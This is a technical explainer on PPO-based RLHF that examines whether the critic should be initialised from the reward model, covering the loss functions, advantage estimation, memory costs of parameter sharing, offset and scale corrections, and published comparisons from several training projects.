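# Initialising the critic from the reward model in language-model reinforcement learning

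## Reward models, critics and the part each plays in PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. It usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the last stage, the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model in this stage is called the policy, or actor.

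The best-known algorithm for the last stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO with language models uses another network, the critic or value model, which reads an unfinished answer and predicts how much reward is still to come. Since 2020, a common way to initialise the critic has been to copy the weights of the trained reward model. This is easy because both networks take in text and output a single number per position. Whether it is a good idea depends on how far the two numbers mean the same thing, and judging that requires knowing what each network learns and how PPO uses their outputs.

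### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes dialogue in terms of states and actions. The state $s_t$ at step $t$ is all the text up to that point, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The next state is the old one with the new token attached. This transition is deterministic, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. All the randomness in an answer therefore comes from the policy's sampling. The episode ends when the policy produces a special end-of-text token.

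Nearly all of the reward arrives at that last token. The reward model reads the prompt $x$ and the whole answer $y$ and returns one score, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Along the way each token also carries a small penalty for departing from the SFT model. With $T$ for the position of the end-of-text token, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} \; + \; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

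Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gives the token, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 where the reference model gives 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty is $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.035. Summed over an answer, these log-ratios estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so practitioners speak of a KL penalty. According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

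The value of 0.05 comes from Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. They plot the rewards for one sampled summary, in which the reward model's score of 4.50 is assigned to the end-of-text token and every other entry is KL penalty. A summary that reaches the length limit has no end-of-text token and, because of how the reward model is trained, no meaningful score. Their code gives such a summary a fixed reward of −1.

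The return from step $t$ is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, but for language models nearly everyone sets $\gamma = 1$. The score is for the whole answer, and Lambert sees no principled reason why an early token should count for less of it. Some algorithms treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, which leaves nothing to predict partway through, so the critic applies when each token is treated as a separate action.

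### The reward model: one score per finished answer

Structurally a reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The body of the transformer, the backbone, stays as it was. In place of the layer that turns its output into probabilities for the next token, there is a linear layer, the head, that turns the same output into one number. Huang and colleagues start the backbone from the SFT model and the head from random weights, and then train both on human comparisons with the loss

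$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the answer that the human labeller chose, $y_r$ the one that the labeller rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One can read $\sigma$ of the difference as the model's probability that a person would choose $y_c$. If both answers get the same score, this probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31.

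This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to all of them would leave it unchanged. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, which matters for anyone who wants to reuse the network. Huang and colleagues set the zero point after training by shifting the head's bias until the human-written reference summaries score 0 on average.

The other feature is that the loss uses only the head's output at the end-of-text token. A transformer produces an output at every position, so the head yields a number after each token of the answer. Gradients from the end-of-text token pass back through the backbone and change how it represents earlier tokens, but training never compares the head's outputs at those tokens with anything. Because the loss uses only the end-of-text output, an answer without that token has no defined reward.

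### The critic: a prediction at every token

The critic's job is to estimate the value function. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as the expected return from a state when the current policy chooses all the remaining actions. For text this reads

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \mid s_t\,\big].$$

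The superscript $\pi$ is easy to overlook, and a good deal depends on it. Suppose a summary is half written, and the policy completes it well 80% of the time, for a score of 2, and badly the other 20%, for a score of −1. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the value of the half-written summary is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1.4$. After more training the policy completes it well 95% of the time, and the value of the very same words is now 1.85. Nothing in the text has changed. A reward model has no such moving target: which of two finished summaries a reader prefers does not depend on who or what wrote them. (The reward model may still become less accurate as the policy drifts towards text unlike its training data, but that is an error in the scores, and the correct scores stay where they were.)

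Training the critic is ordinary regression. The policy writes a batch of answers, the training program adds up the rewards from each token onward, and the critic, with weights $\psi$, minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\big(V_\psi(s_t) - \hat G_t\big)^2\big],$$

in which $\hat G_t$ is the return that the sampled answer obtained, or an estimate of it. The average runs over every token of every answer. Since the target is a return and not a comparison, the absolute level counts here: a critic whose predictions are all 3 points too high pays for it at each position, whereas a reward model with the same offset would have an unchanged loss. The return also contains the KL penalties still ahead, which no reward model has seen in its training.

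Many implementations deliberately limit how fast the critic changes. Huang and colleagues clip the value loss with a range of 0.2, and Lambert includes code for this kind of clipping. The code computes the squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with that prediction held within 0.2 of its value at sampling time, and keeps the larger error. Once a prediction has moved more than 0.2 towards its target, the clipped error is larger and its gradient is zero. A critic that starts several points off therefore needs multiple batches to correct its predictions.

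### From predictions to advantages

PPO is a policy-gradient method: it raises the probability of tokens that led to good results and lowers the probability of tokens that led to bad ones. The simplest measure of a result is the return. It gives the right gradient on average, but a very noisy one, because the same final score is applied to every token in the answer, good or bad. Subtracting a prediction of the return that depends only on the state removes much of the noise without changing the average gradient. The difference is the advantage, the amount by which a token turned out better than the policy's usual continuation from that state.

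The building block for estimating it is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the value after the last token counted as zero. For a token in the middle of an answer $r_t$ is only a small penalty, so $\delta_t$ is more or less the jump in the critic's prediction when the token appears. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up these errors with shrinking weights. With $\gamma = 1$ it is

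$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T .$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum reduces to $G_t - V(s_t)$, the observed return minus the critic's prediction at $s_t$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first temporal-difference error remains. Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda = 1$ gives high variance but adds no bias to the gradient, however inaccurate the critic is, and that any smaller $\lambda$ lowers the variance but adds bias when the critic is wrong.

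In a fictitious example, an answer has three tokens, the last of which is the end-of-text token. The reward model gives the answer a score of 2.0, and each token incurs a KL penalty of 0.1 (larger than usual, to keep the sums readable), so the rewards are −0.1, −0.1 and 1.9. The critic makes a prediction before each token, and its three predictions are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (end of text) |
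|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $r_t$ | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Return $G_t$ | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ | −0.1 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.4 | −0.1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.1 | 1.9 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.4 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.4 − 1.1 + 1.4 = 0.7 | −1.1 + 1.4 = 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.23 ≈ 0.62 | −1.1 + 0.95 × 1.4 = 0.23 | 1.4 |

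The critic's prediction fell by a full point when the second token appeared. On that evidence alone (the case $\lambda = 0$), the token's advantage would be −1.1 and PPO would make the token less likely. But the finished answer scored well, and at $\lambda = 1$ the observed score outweighs the critic's low prediction, giving the token an advantage of 0.3. The result is nearly the same at $\lambda = 0.95$.

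That closeness depends on the answer being short. At $\lambda = 0.95$, which Lambert gives as a common default for language models and Huang and colleagues also use, the weight on a later error halves about every 13 or 14 tokens. The summaries in Huang and colleagues' work are at most 53 tokens long, and for the first token of a summary that long, the error at the last token has a weight of only $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%. In an answer of several hundred tokens, that weight is close to zero, and the advantage of an early token depends almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens.

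$\lambda$ also affects the critic's regression targets. These are often computed as the advantage plus the critic's old prediction, as in Lambert's GAE code. At $\lambda = 1$ this sum is the return, so the three targets in the example are 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. At $\lambda = 0.95$ they are about 1.62, 1.73 and 1.9, because they include some of the critic's earlier predictions.

### The policy update and the four models

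With the advantages in hand, PPO updates the policy. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of token $a_t$ under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

usually with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The ratio starts at 1 and moves as the optimiser takes several steps on the same batch. If a token had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage, the objective grows until the probability reaches 0.36 and is flat from there on, so there is no incentive to go further on the strength of one batch. For a negative advantage the floor is 0.24. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average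 of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other restraint.

The clip limits how far a token's probability moves but doesn't ensure that it moves in the right direction. The sign of $\hat A_t$ sets the direction, and the critic helps determine that sign at every token. Implementations commonly also rescale the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as Huang and colleagues do, so the policy update depends on how a token's advantage compares with the others in its batch.

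A PPO run of this kind keeps four models in memory. The policy writes the answers and learns from them. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, the reward model supplies the final score, and both stay frozen. The critic supplies the predictions and learns alongside the policy. Zheng and colleagues start the policy and the reference model from one SFT model with 7 billion parameters and the critic from the reward model, as OpenAI's summarisation team had done in 2020. At the outset of such a run, then, the reward model and the critic share their weights, but PPO asks different things of them:

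| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt and a finished answer | The prompt and the answer so far |
| Training data | Pairs of answers with a human choice between them | Answers from the current policy, with their rewards |
| Target | A higher score for the chosen answer; only the difference counts | The return from this point on, as an absolute number |
| Where the loss applies | The end-of-text token | Every token of the answer |
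| Does the right output change as the policy changes? | No | Yes |

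## How the copy is made, and what is shared

The practice of initialising the critic from the reward model comes from OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They made the critic a separate transformer that shared no weights with the policy, and they initialised it with the reward model's weights. Later projects often adopted both choices together, but the 2020 experiments tested only the use of a separate transformer.

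### A critic with its own parameters

An earlier OpenAI project, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, used a single network for the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues dropped that design because they expected the critic's updates to destroy part of the pretrained policy early in training. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, and a critic with an untrained head is wrong at almost every token. If returns are around 3 and predictions around 0, the value loss sends a gradient into the backbone three times as large as it would with errors of 1. In a shared network, the policy relies on the same backbone to write coherent sentences, and the value loss has no term that preserves this ability.

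An appendix to the paper compares the reward obtained when training with a shared network and with separate networks. The separate networks clearly did better but needed more memory. The result appears only as a plot, with no numbers in the text, and the measure is the learned reward itself. The paper shows elsewhere that this reward can keep rising while human readers like the summaries less, so the ablation shows how well PPO optimised its objective and is only indirect evidence about the quality of the summaries.

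A separate network also allows the critic to start from the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, because a critic that shares the policy's backbone has to start from the policy's weights. They report no separate critic with any other start, such as the SFT model, so their ablation supports giving the critic its own network but provides no evidence about which weights to initialise it with.

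### From one paper to a convention

OpenAI kept the arrangement in 2022 for InstructGPT, its first models trained to follow the instructions of API users. The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while the reward model and the critic copied from it had 6 billion each. OpenAI chose the smaller size because it saved a great deal of compute, and because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made such a model less suitable for initialising the critic.

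Later open reproductions by Zheng and colleagues (2023) and by Huang and colleagues, who reproduced the summarisation work, initialised the critic as a copy of the reward model. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists a critic copied from the reward model as part of the most common and simplest PPO setup.

One reason to initialise the critic from the reward model is that their architectures match, which makes copying convenient. Another is that the reward model's backbone has already learnt to represent the features that separate good answers from bad ones, which a critic would otherwise have to learn from the returns. Huang and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Noukhovitch and colleagues, write that a warm-started critic can also help the policy by greatly improving the first gradients and reducing drift, in which the policy moves away from its starting point and loses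 other abilities as a result.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, applies the practice in a setting where the second reason is weaker. The policy learns from verifiable rewards, such as whether the final answer to a school mathematics problem is correct. The critic still starts from a general reward model, which *Tulu 3* calls the standard setup, although no reward model is used for scoring. Its initial weights predict which answer people prefer, and it has to learn to predict whether an answer will be correct. The two criteria overlap, but a well-presented wrong answer may rank high on preference and still earn no verifiable reward.

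### Copied once, shared live, or frozen with adapters

People use "parameter sharing" for three arrangements that differ a good deal in cost and risk.

The 2020 arrangement copies the reward model's weights into the critic once, so the two networks have the same weights only until the critic's first update. The program must store the copy separately, because if both networks use the same weights in memory, every update to the critic also changes the rewards.

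This is the safest arrangement for the policy, since the critic's gradients never reach it, but it needs the most memory. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. In a typical mixed-precision setup, a trained weight takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight in 16-bit form, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy and 4 for each running average. A critic with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 7 × 16 = 112 GB, not counting activations, the intermediate results stored for computing gradients. The frozen reward model it was copied from needs only 2 bytes per weight, or 14 GB. The trainable copy takes eight times as much memory as the original and does not fit on a single 80 GB graphics card.

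Sharing one backbone throughout training, as in the 2019 project, removes nearly all of this overhead. The policy and the critic are two heads on one transformer, and both losses update it. A linear value head adds only a few thousand weights. The risk is the interference that Stiennon and colleagues wanted to avoid. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark for multi-turn tasks such as text games, also puts a linear value head on the policy's transformer. In some of its PPO runs, mostly in a maze task, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. The benchmark's creators did not know why, so these runs are consistent with interference but don't establish it as the cause.

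The remaining arrangement freezes the backbone and trains only small additions to it. Santacroce and colleagues use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix unchanged and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices, to it. Their method, Hydra-RLHF, starts with one backbone that has both a language head and a reward head. They train it on the sum of the next-token loss on the preferred answers and the reward-model loss, which usually has a weight of 0.1. Then they freeze it and attach two adapters, one for the policy and one for the critic. With one adapter switched on, the backbone works as the policy or the critic. With both off, the language head gives the reference model's probabilities and the reward head gives the reward model's score, so one backbone fills all four roles.

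LoRA adapters normally start with one of their two thin matrices at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing. In this design, the critic therefore starts from the reward model automatically, and its first predictions are identical to the reward model's outputs. A less drastic version works with an ordinary reward model. The policy and reference model share one frozen backbone, and the critic and reward model share another. Santacroce and colleagues report that this uses about 20% less memory than LoRA training with four separate backbones, with equal performance.

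With their settings, an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 320 million weights, which take about 5 GB of memory with Adam. The totals for a complete PPO run, again without activations, are as follows.

| Arrangement | In training | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time copy | Policy 112 GB, critic 112 GB | Reference model 14 GB, reward model 14 GB | 252 GB |
| Live shared backbone | Policy and critic together 112 GB | Reference model 14 GB, reward model 14 GB | 140 GB |
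| One frozen backbone, two adapters | Two adapters, 5 GB each | One backbone, 14 GB | 24 GB |

Santacroce and colleagues found that the models took up 53.2 GB on each graphics card with LoRA and four backbones, and 15.9 GB with Hydra. They used the freed memory for larger batches, and the time per training sample fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

They also ran a test of interference that is probably cleaner, comparing two adapters with a single joint adapter, in which the policy and the critic train the same small set of weights. Both variants start from the same backbone and heads, so they differ mainly in whether the policy and the critic share adapter weights. GPT-4 compared the outputs of all methods on four datasets. The average win rate was 55.5% with two adapters and 46.5% with the joint adapter, which is below the 48.5% of the model both variants started from. They also needed several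 attempts to find workable settings for the joint adapter. It used 1.6 GB less memory per card.

The results varied by dataset. The joint adapter did slightly better on a set of open chatbot data (52.1% against 51.0%). Most of the average gap comes from the Reddit summaries, where it did 18 points worse, and from StackExchange questions, where it did 15 points worse and the policy learned to repeat its answers. With a smaller model of 1.3 billion parameters, the joint adapter again did worse, by an average of about 5 points across two datasets. Interference can undo everything that PPO would have gained, though it does not spoil every run.

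### An untrained critic on a live backbone

More recently, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) measured the effect of a cold start for such a critic in *Knowing When to Ask*. They train language models to decide when a question calls for a search or a calculation. Each response is divided into segments: writing a tool call, extracting what is useful from the result, and finally committing to an answer. At each boundary, the critic predicts the probability that the final answer will be correct, and a segment's advantage is the change in that prediction from its start to its end. Only the last segment's advantage includes the actual reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ in the previous section, applied to segments instead of tokens.

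The critic is a two-layer head on the policy's own backbone. A rule supplies the reward, so there is no reward model to copy and the head starts untrained. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the critic alone for about 2,000 steps before PPO starts, a form of value pretraining. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two facts from Wikipedia, their 7-billion-parameter model answered 47.9% of the questions correctly with this warm-up and 39.2% without it, though the second figure comes from a single run. At 3 billion parameters, with three runs each, the gap was larger, at 40.4% against 29.6%.

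Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, a concern already raised in 2020, is that the untrained critic's early gradients damage the shared backbone, which later policy training has to undo. The second is that poor predictions make most of the advantages poor too, whether or not the critic shares a backbone with the policy. Without the warm-up, the critic could barely distinguish questions the model could answer unaided from those that needed a tool. It scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 after the warm-up.

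The paper's own baseline suggests that poor predictions account for a good part of the 9-point loss. The baseline is a standard token-level PPO method, and the table of settings lists its critic's backbone as frozen, so its critic could hardly have damaged the policy. Yet it also lost 5.3 points on HotpotQA without a warm-up (37.5% against 42.8%). The comparison is loose, because the baseline uses $\lambda = 0.95$ and depends less on the critic's predictions than the segment-level method does. A direct test would give the segment-level method an untrained critic with a separate backbone. For now, the 9 points measure the effect of an untrained critic in a method that depends heavily on it, and the share that comes from the unfrozen backbone is unknown.

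### Carrying the weights over

Before making a one-time copy, one has to check that the reward model uses the same tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) as the policy, because the critic must output one prediction for each of the policy's tokens. A reward model with a different tokeniser can still score finished answers once they are converted to text and tokenised again. But its tokens would not line up with the policy's, so a prediction between two of its tokens may fall in the middle of one of the policy's. The simplest way to avoid this is to build the policy and the reward model from the same SFT model, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

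The critic and the policy need not be the same size, as InstructGPT shows. Equal sizes are still common, and one argument for them is that the critic has to predict how the policy will continue an answer, which a much smaller network may do badly.

The side on which text is padded makes little difference. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models with padding tokens on the right of the text, but generation in PPO requires them on the left of the prompt. When they adjusted the token positions for this, the average score of their largest reward model changed by about 0.0005.

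The reward model's head can be copied along with the backbone or replaced. Stiennon and colleagues copy all the reward model's parameters, including the head, so the critic's first predictions are the reward model's outputs on unfinished text. In 2024, the developers of InternLM2, a Chinese family of open models, kept the backbone but discarded the head. A new head needs starting weights. For a new reward head, Huang and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the backbone's output. If those values are about 1 in size, the head's first outputs are random numbers of about the same size, which would add that much noise to a critic's predictions.

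Initialising the head to zeros avoids the noise, because every prediction starts at 0. The gradient reaches the backbone through the head's weights, so if the head is linear, the first step also leaves the backbone unchanged. Kumar and colleagues initialise the last layer to zeros in both their own critic and the baseline's.

### Matching the critic to PPO's rewards

The shift that centres a reward model's scores on the reference answers can be large and unpredictable. When Huang and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models with four random seeds, the mean score on the validation set was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds.

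Whether the critic gets the shift depends on where the program stores it. Huang and colleagues put it in the head's bias, so copying the head also copies the shift. If the program instead subtracts a constant after the reward model has run, the copy lacks the shift, and all of the critic's predictions are off by the same amount.

At first sight a uniform error should do no harm, since PPO commonly rescales the advantages of a batch to mean 0. That is true at $\lambda = 1$, where every advantage shifts equally. It fails at $\lambda = 0.95$. If every prediction is too high by $c$, the error cancels in each temporal-difference error except the last, which has no later prediction to subtract from. The advantage of token $t$ is then off by

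$$-\,c\,\lambda^{\,T-t}.$$

Suppose $c$ is 4 and a summary has 53 tokens. The advantage is 4 points too low for the end-of-text token, only 0.28 too low for the first token, and 1.41 too low on average. After PPO subtracts the batch mean, but before it divides by the standard deviation, the first token's advantage is 1.13 too high and the last token's is 2.59 too low. The policy would learn to favour early tokens and avoid late ones, especially the end-of-text token, for reasons unrelated to the text.

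The error goes away as the critic learns. With the value clipping that Huang and colleagues use, predictions move by roughly 0.2 per batch, so correcting a 4-point error takes about 20 batches, or 1% of a run as long as theirs. But the policy is also learning from these first batches. Subtracting $c$ from the head's bias before training removes the error without adding computation to the run.

The critic's scale should also match the reward's. Santacroce and colleagues normalise their reward models to a range from −1 to 1, and here again the critic should start from the normalised version. Normalisation inside the PPO loop is easier to miss. Huang and colleagues describe an optional step, reward whitening, which divides all per-token rewards in a minibatch by their standard deviation. Nearly all of these rewards are close to 0, so the standard deviation is small. If summaries of 53 tokens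 score +2 or −2 equally often, and KL penalties are ignored, the standard deviation over all tokens is $\sqrt{4/53} \approx 0.27$, and the whitened final rewards are about +7.3 and −7.3. A critic copied from the reward model predicts values between −2 and +2, but the whitened returns are more than three times as large.

Because the head is linear, one can correct both errors exactly. If PPO uses the reward $(r - c)/k$ in place of the score $r$, the matching critic has the head's weights divided by $k$, and the bias reduced by $c$ and then divided by $k$. The correction is exact only if $c$ and $k$ are fixed. Whitening computes a new $k$ for every minibatch, so a correction based on the first few batches gets the critic close, and training has to correct the remaining error.

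The critic needs no correction for the KL penalty at the start, because in the first batch the policy still equals the reference model and every penalty is 0. The penalty then grows, and the critic has to learn it during PPO. The final policies of Stiennon and colleagues had a KL divergence from the SFT model of 18 at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 at 6.7 billion. At their $\beta$ of 0.05, this amounts to penalties of 0.9 and 0.7 points per summary.

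### Learning rates and a check on the copy

Published runs disagree on how fast the critic should learn.

| Run | Policy's learning rate | Critic's learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7 billion parameters | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | The same |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | The same |
| *OpenRLHF*, 7 billion parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Baseline of Kumar and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

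The two summarisation projects report one learning rate for PPO as a whole. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents an open-source training library, reports a critic learning rate 18 times that of the policy and gives stability as the reason. Kumar and colleagues use a factor of 10 in their baseline. A higher rate lets the critic correct a wrong offset or scale sooner and keep up better with a changing policy, but it also overwrites anything useful in the copied weights sooner. None of these runs varied the critic's rate on its own, so the table shows which rates people have used, not which work best.

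Some implementations also multiply the value loss by a coefficient; Huang and colleagues use 0.1. When the policy and critic train a shared backbone, this coefficient sets how strongly the critic's gradients compete with the policy's. It matters less in a separate critic, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor.

It is hard to tell how a particular run set all this up from the library alone, because TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and NeMo are all configurable and their defaults can change between releases. The run's configuration is a better place to find the checkpoint from which the critic loaded its weights, the critic's learning rate and any normalisation of the rewards. The head needs a separate check, because reward models and critics often store it under different names, and loading code that finds no match may initialise the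 head randomly and print only a warning.

A short test before the first update catches this and most of the other mistakes. The test runs a few dozen finished answers through both networks and compares the outputs at the end-of-text token with the rewards that PPO will use. If the copy is complete and the offset and scale are right, the numbers agree up to rounding.

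## What comparisons of starting points found

Even an exact copy of the reward model can be a worse starting point for the critic than the SFT model. Testing which is better requires PPO runs that differ only in the critic's initial weights. At least three teams have published such a comparison, each with a different policy, reward and measure of success.

| | Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | InternLM2, 2024 | *Tulu 3*, 2024 |
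|---|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | SFT model, 7 billion parameters | SFT model, size not given for this test | Development checkpoint, already trained on preferences |
| Prompts | Chinese requests testing helpfulness and harmlessness | Mixed queries, about 200,000 in the main run | 7,473 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) |
| Source of the reward | Reward model | Reward model | 10 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0 |
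| Alternative to the reward model | SFT model with a new head | SFT model | The policy's own checkpoint |
| What they measured | Training curves, including KL divergence | Critic's loss and reward model's score | GSM8K test score and average over all benchmarks |
| Repeated runs | None mentioned | None mentioned | Six KL penalties for each start |

### Dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model

Zheng and colleagues considered the reward model, the conventional starting point for a critic, imperfect for that role because it scores only whole responses. They then tested two changes to their PPO set-up. The first started the critic from the SFT model with a randomly initialised head. The second added value pretraining, which they continued until the critic's prediction loss was close to zero.

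The reward-model start and the SFT start differed only early in training. Training fluctuated about equally with both and converged to similar results. Value pretraining made training more stable, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a general replacement for learning-rate warm-up. Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines value pretraining with the reward-model start. They don't argue separately for keeping that start, but the similar results gave little reason to abandon it.

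The evidence consists of plotted curves, on which a difference of a few per cent would be hard to see. In one of the plotted runs, the policy started from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, and its language deteriorated badly. This shows that the set-up could reveal a very large effect, but it is little evidence that it could reveal a small one. The runs also used a random subset of the team's Chinese data, and the team stopped them once it could tell the methods apart, before they reached their best results.

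The two critics differed in more than preference training. Zheng and colleagues built their Chinese reward model and SFT model from the same pretrained model, OpenChineseLLaMA. They trained the reward model on about 30,000 human comparisons, and the SFT model on two passes over a million instruction examples. The critic initialised from the reward model had therefore learnt something about preferences but had seen far less dialogue than the one initialised from the SFT model. It did have a little practice at dialogue, because the reward model's loss included next-token prediction on the preferred answers. The similar results could mean that neither kind of training matters to a critic, or that both helped about equally.

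Some of the early difference may also come from the scale of the rewards. PPO-max normalises each reward using the running mean and variance of earlier rewards, then clips it. Unless the team adjusted the copied head for this, the critic started with the wrong offset and scale, even if its backbone was useful.

In the same project, the reward model predicted human choices about as accurately after 200 of 1,000 training steps as it did after a complete pass over the data, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results. This suggests that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a reward model to initialise the critic. However, the reward model also supplies the rewards in this set-up, so the results could be due to the critic's initialisation, the rewards or both.

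### InternLM2: behind at first, then ahead

"InternLM2 Technical Report" describes a more direct test of what preference training adds. Its reward model started from the SFT model and was trained on up to 2.4 million comparisons, 80 times as many as Zheng and colleagues used. A critic copied from this reward model therefore had the same supervised fine-tuning as one copied from the SFT model, plus the preference training.

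In the first few iterations of PPO, the critic initialised from the reward model had larger losses than the one initialised from the SFT model. After about 20 iterations, its losses were consistently lower, and the policy trained with it earned higher rewards. Twenty iterations is about 5% of the main training run, which took about 400. It amounts to roughly 10,000 answers, assuming one answer to each of the roughly 500 queries per iteration.

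The developers suggest that the early losses reflect a difference between scoring answers and predicting values, and that the later advantage arises because the reward model has learned more about what makes an answer good. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

The critic did not include the reward model's head, so an inherited wrong offset could not have caused its early deficit. The excess loss must come from the backbone or from the random weights of the new head. The form of the input may have contributed. The InternLM2 reward model takes a system prompt that specifies which kind of preference to apply, for example in a particular domain. The critic receives the text without this prompt, so the copied backbone had to process input that differed from its training data.

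It is unclear how much value pretraining affected the result. In the main recipe, the developers trained the critic alone for 50 iterations before the policy began to learn, but they do not say whether both critics in the comparison went through this phase. If both did, it is surprising that the critic initialised from the reward model was still behind when PPO began. If not, 50 iterations of pretraining might have removed the early deficit before it could affect the policy.

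The InternLM2 comparison used a weak measure of success. The reward model that supplied one critic's initial weights also scored both policies, and the developers report no benchmark scores or human ratings for either policy. Zheng and colleagues found in their own PPO runs that higher rewards did not mean better answers, as judged by human readers or GPT-4. The InternLM2 result is therefore evidence that starting the critic from the reward model helped PPO raise the reward score, which is a critic's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the answers improved.

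### Mathematics with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* avoids this problem because a program checks whether the final answer is correct. The policy had already gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or critic. One critic started from the same DPO checkpoint as the policy, and the other from a general reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference comparisons. Both starting points had been trained on preferences, but only the reward model had been trained to score answers with a single number.

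The project tested both starting points with six KL penalties, from $\beta = 0.1$ down to 0.001. Initialising the critic from the reward model gave the highest score on the GSM8K test set and higher average scores across all benchmarks. Both starting points gave improvements over the initial checkpoint.

The size of the advantage appears only on a plot, but other results from the project suggest its order of magnitude. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, the whole reinforcement-learning stage, on a broader mixture of prompts, raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%. If the runs in the comparison gained about as much, and the weaker start achieved part of the gain, the two starts were probably no more than a few points apart. The test set has 1,319 problems. At a score of 87%, the standard error from the choice of problems is

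$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{1319}} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

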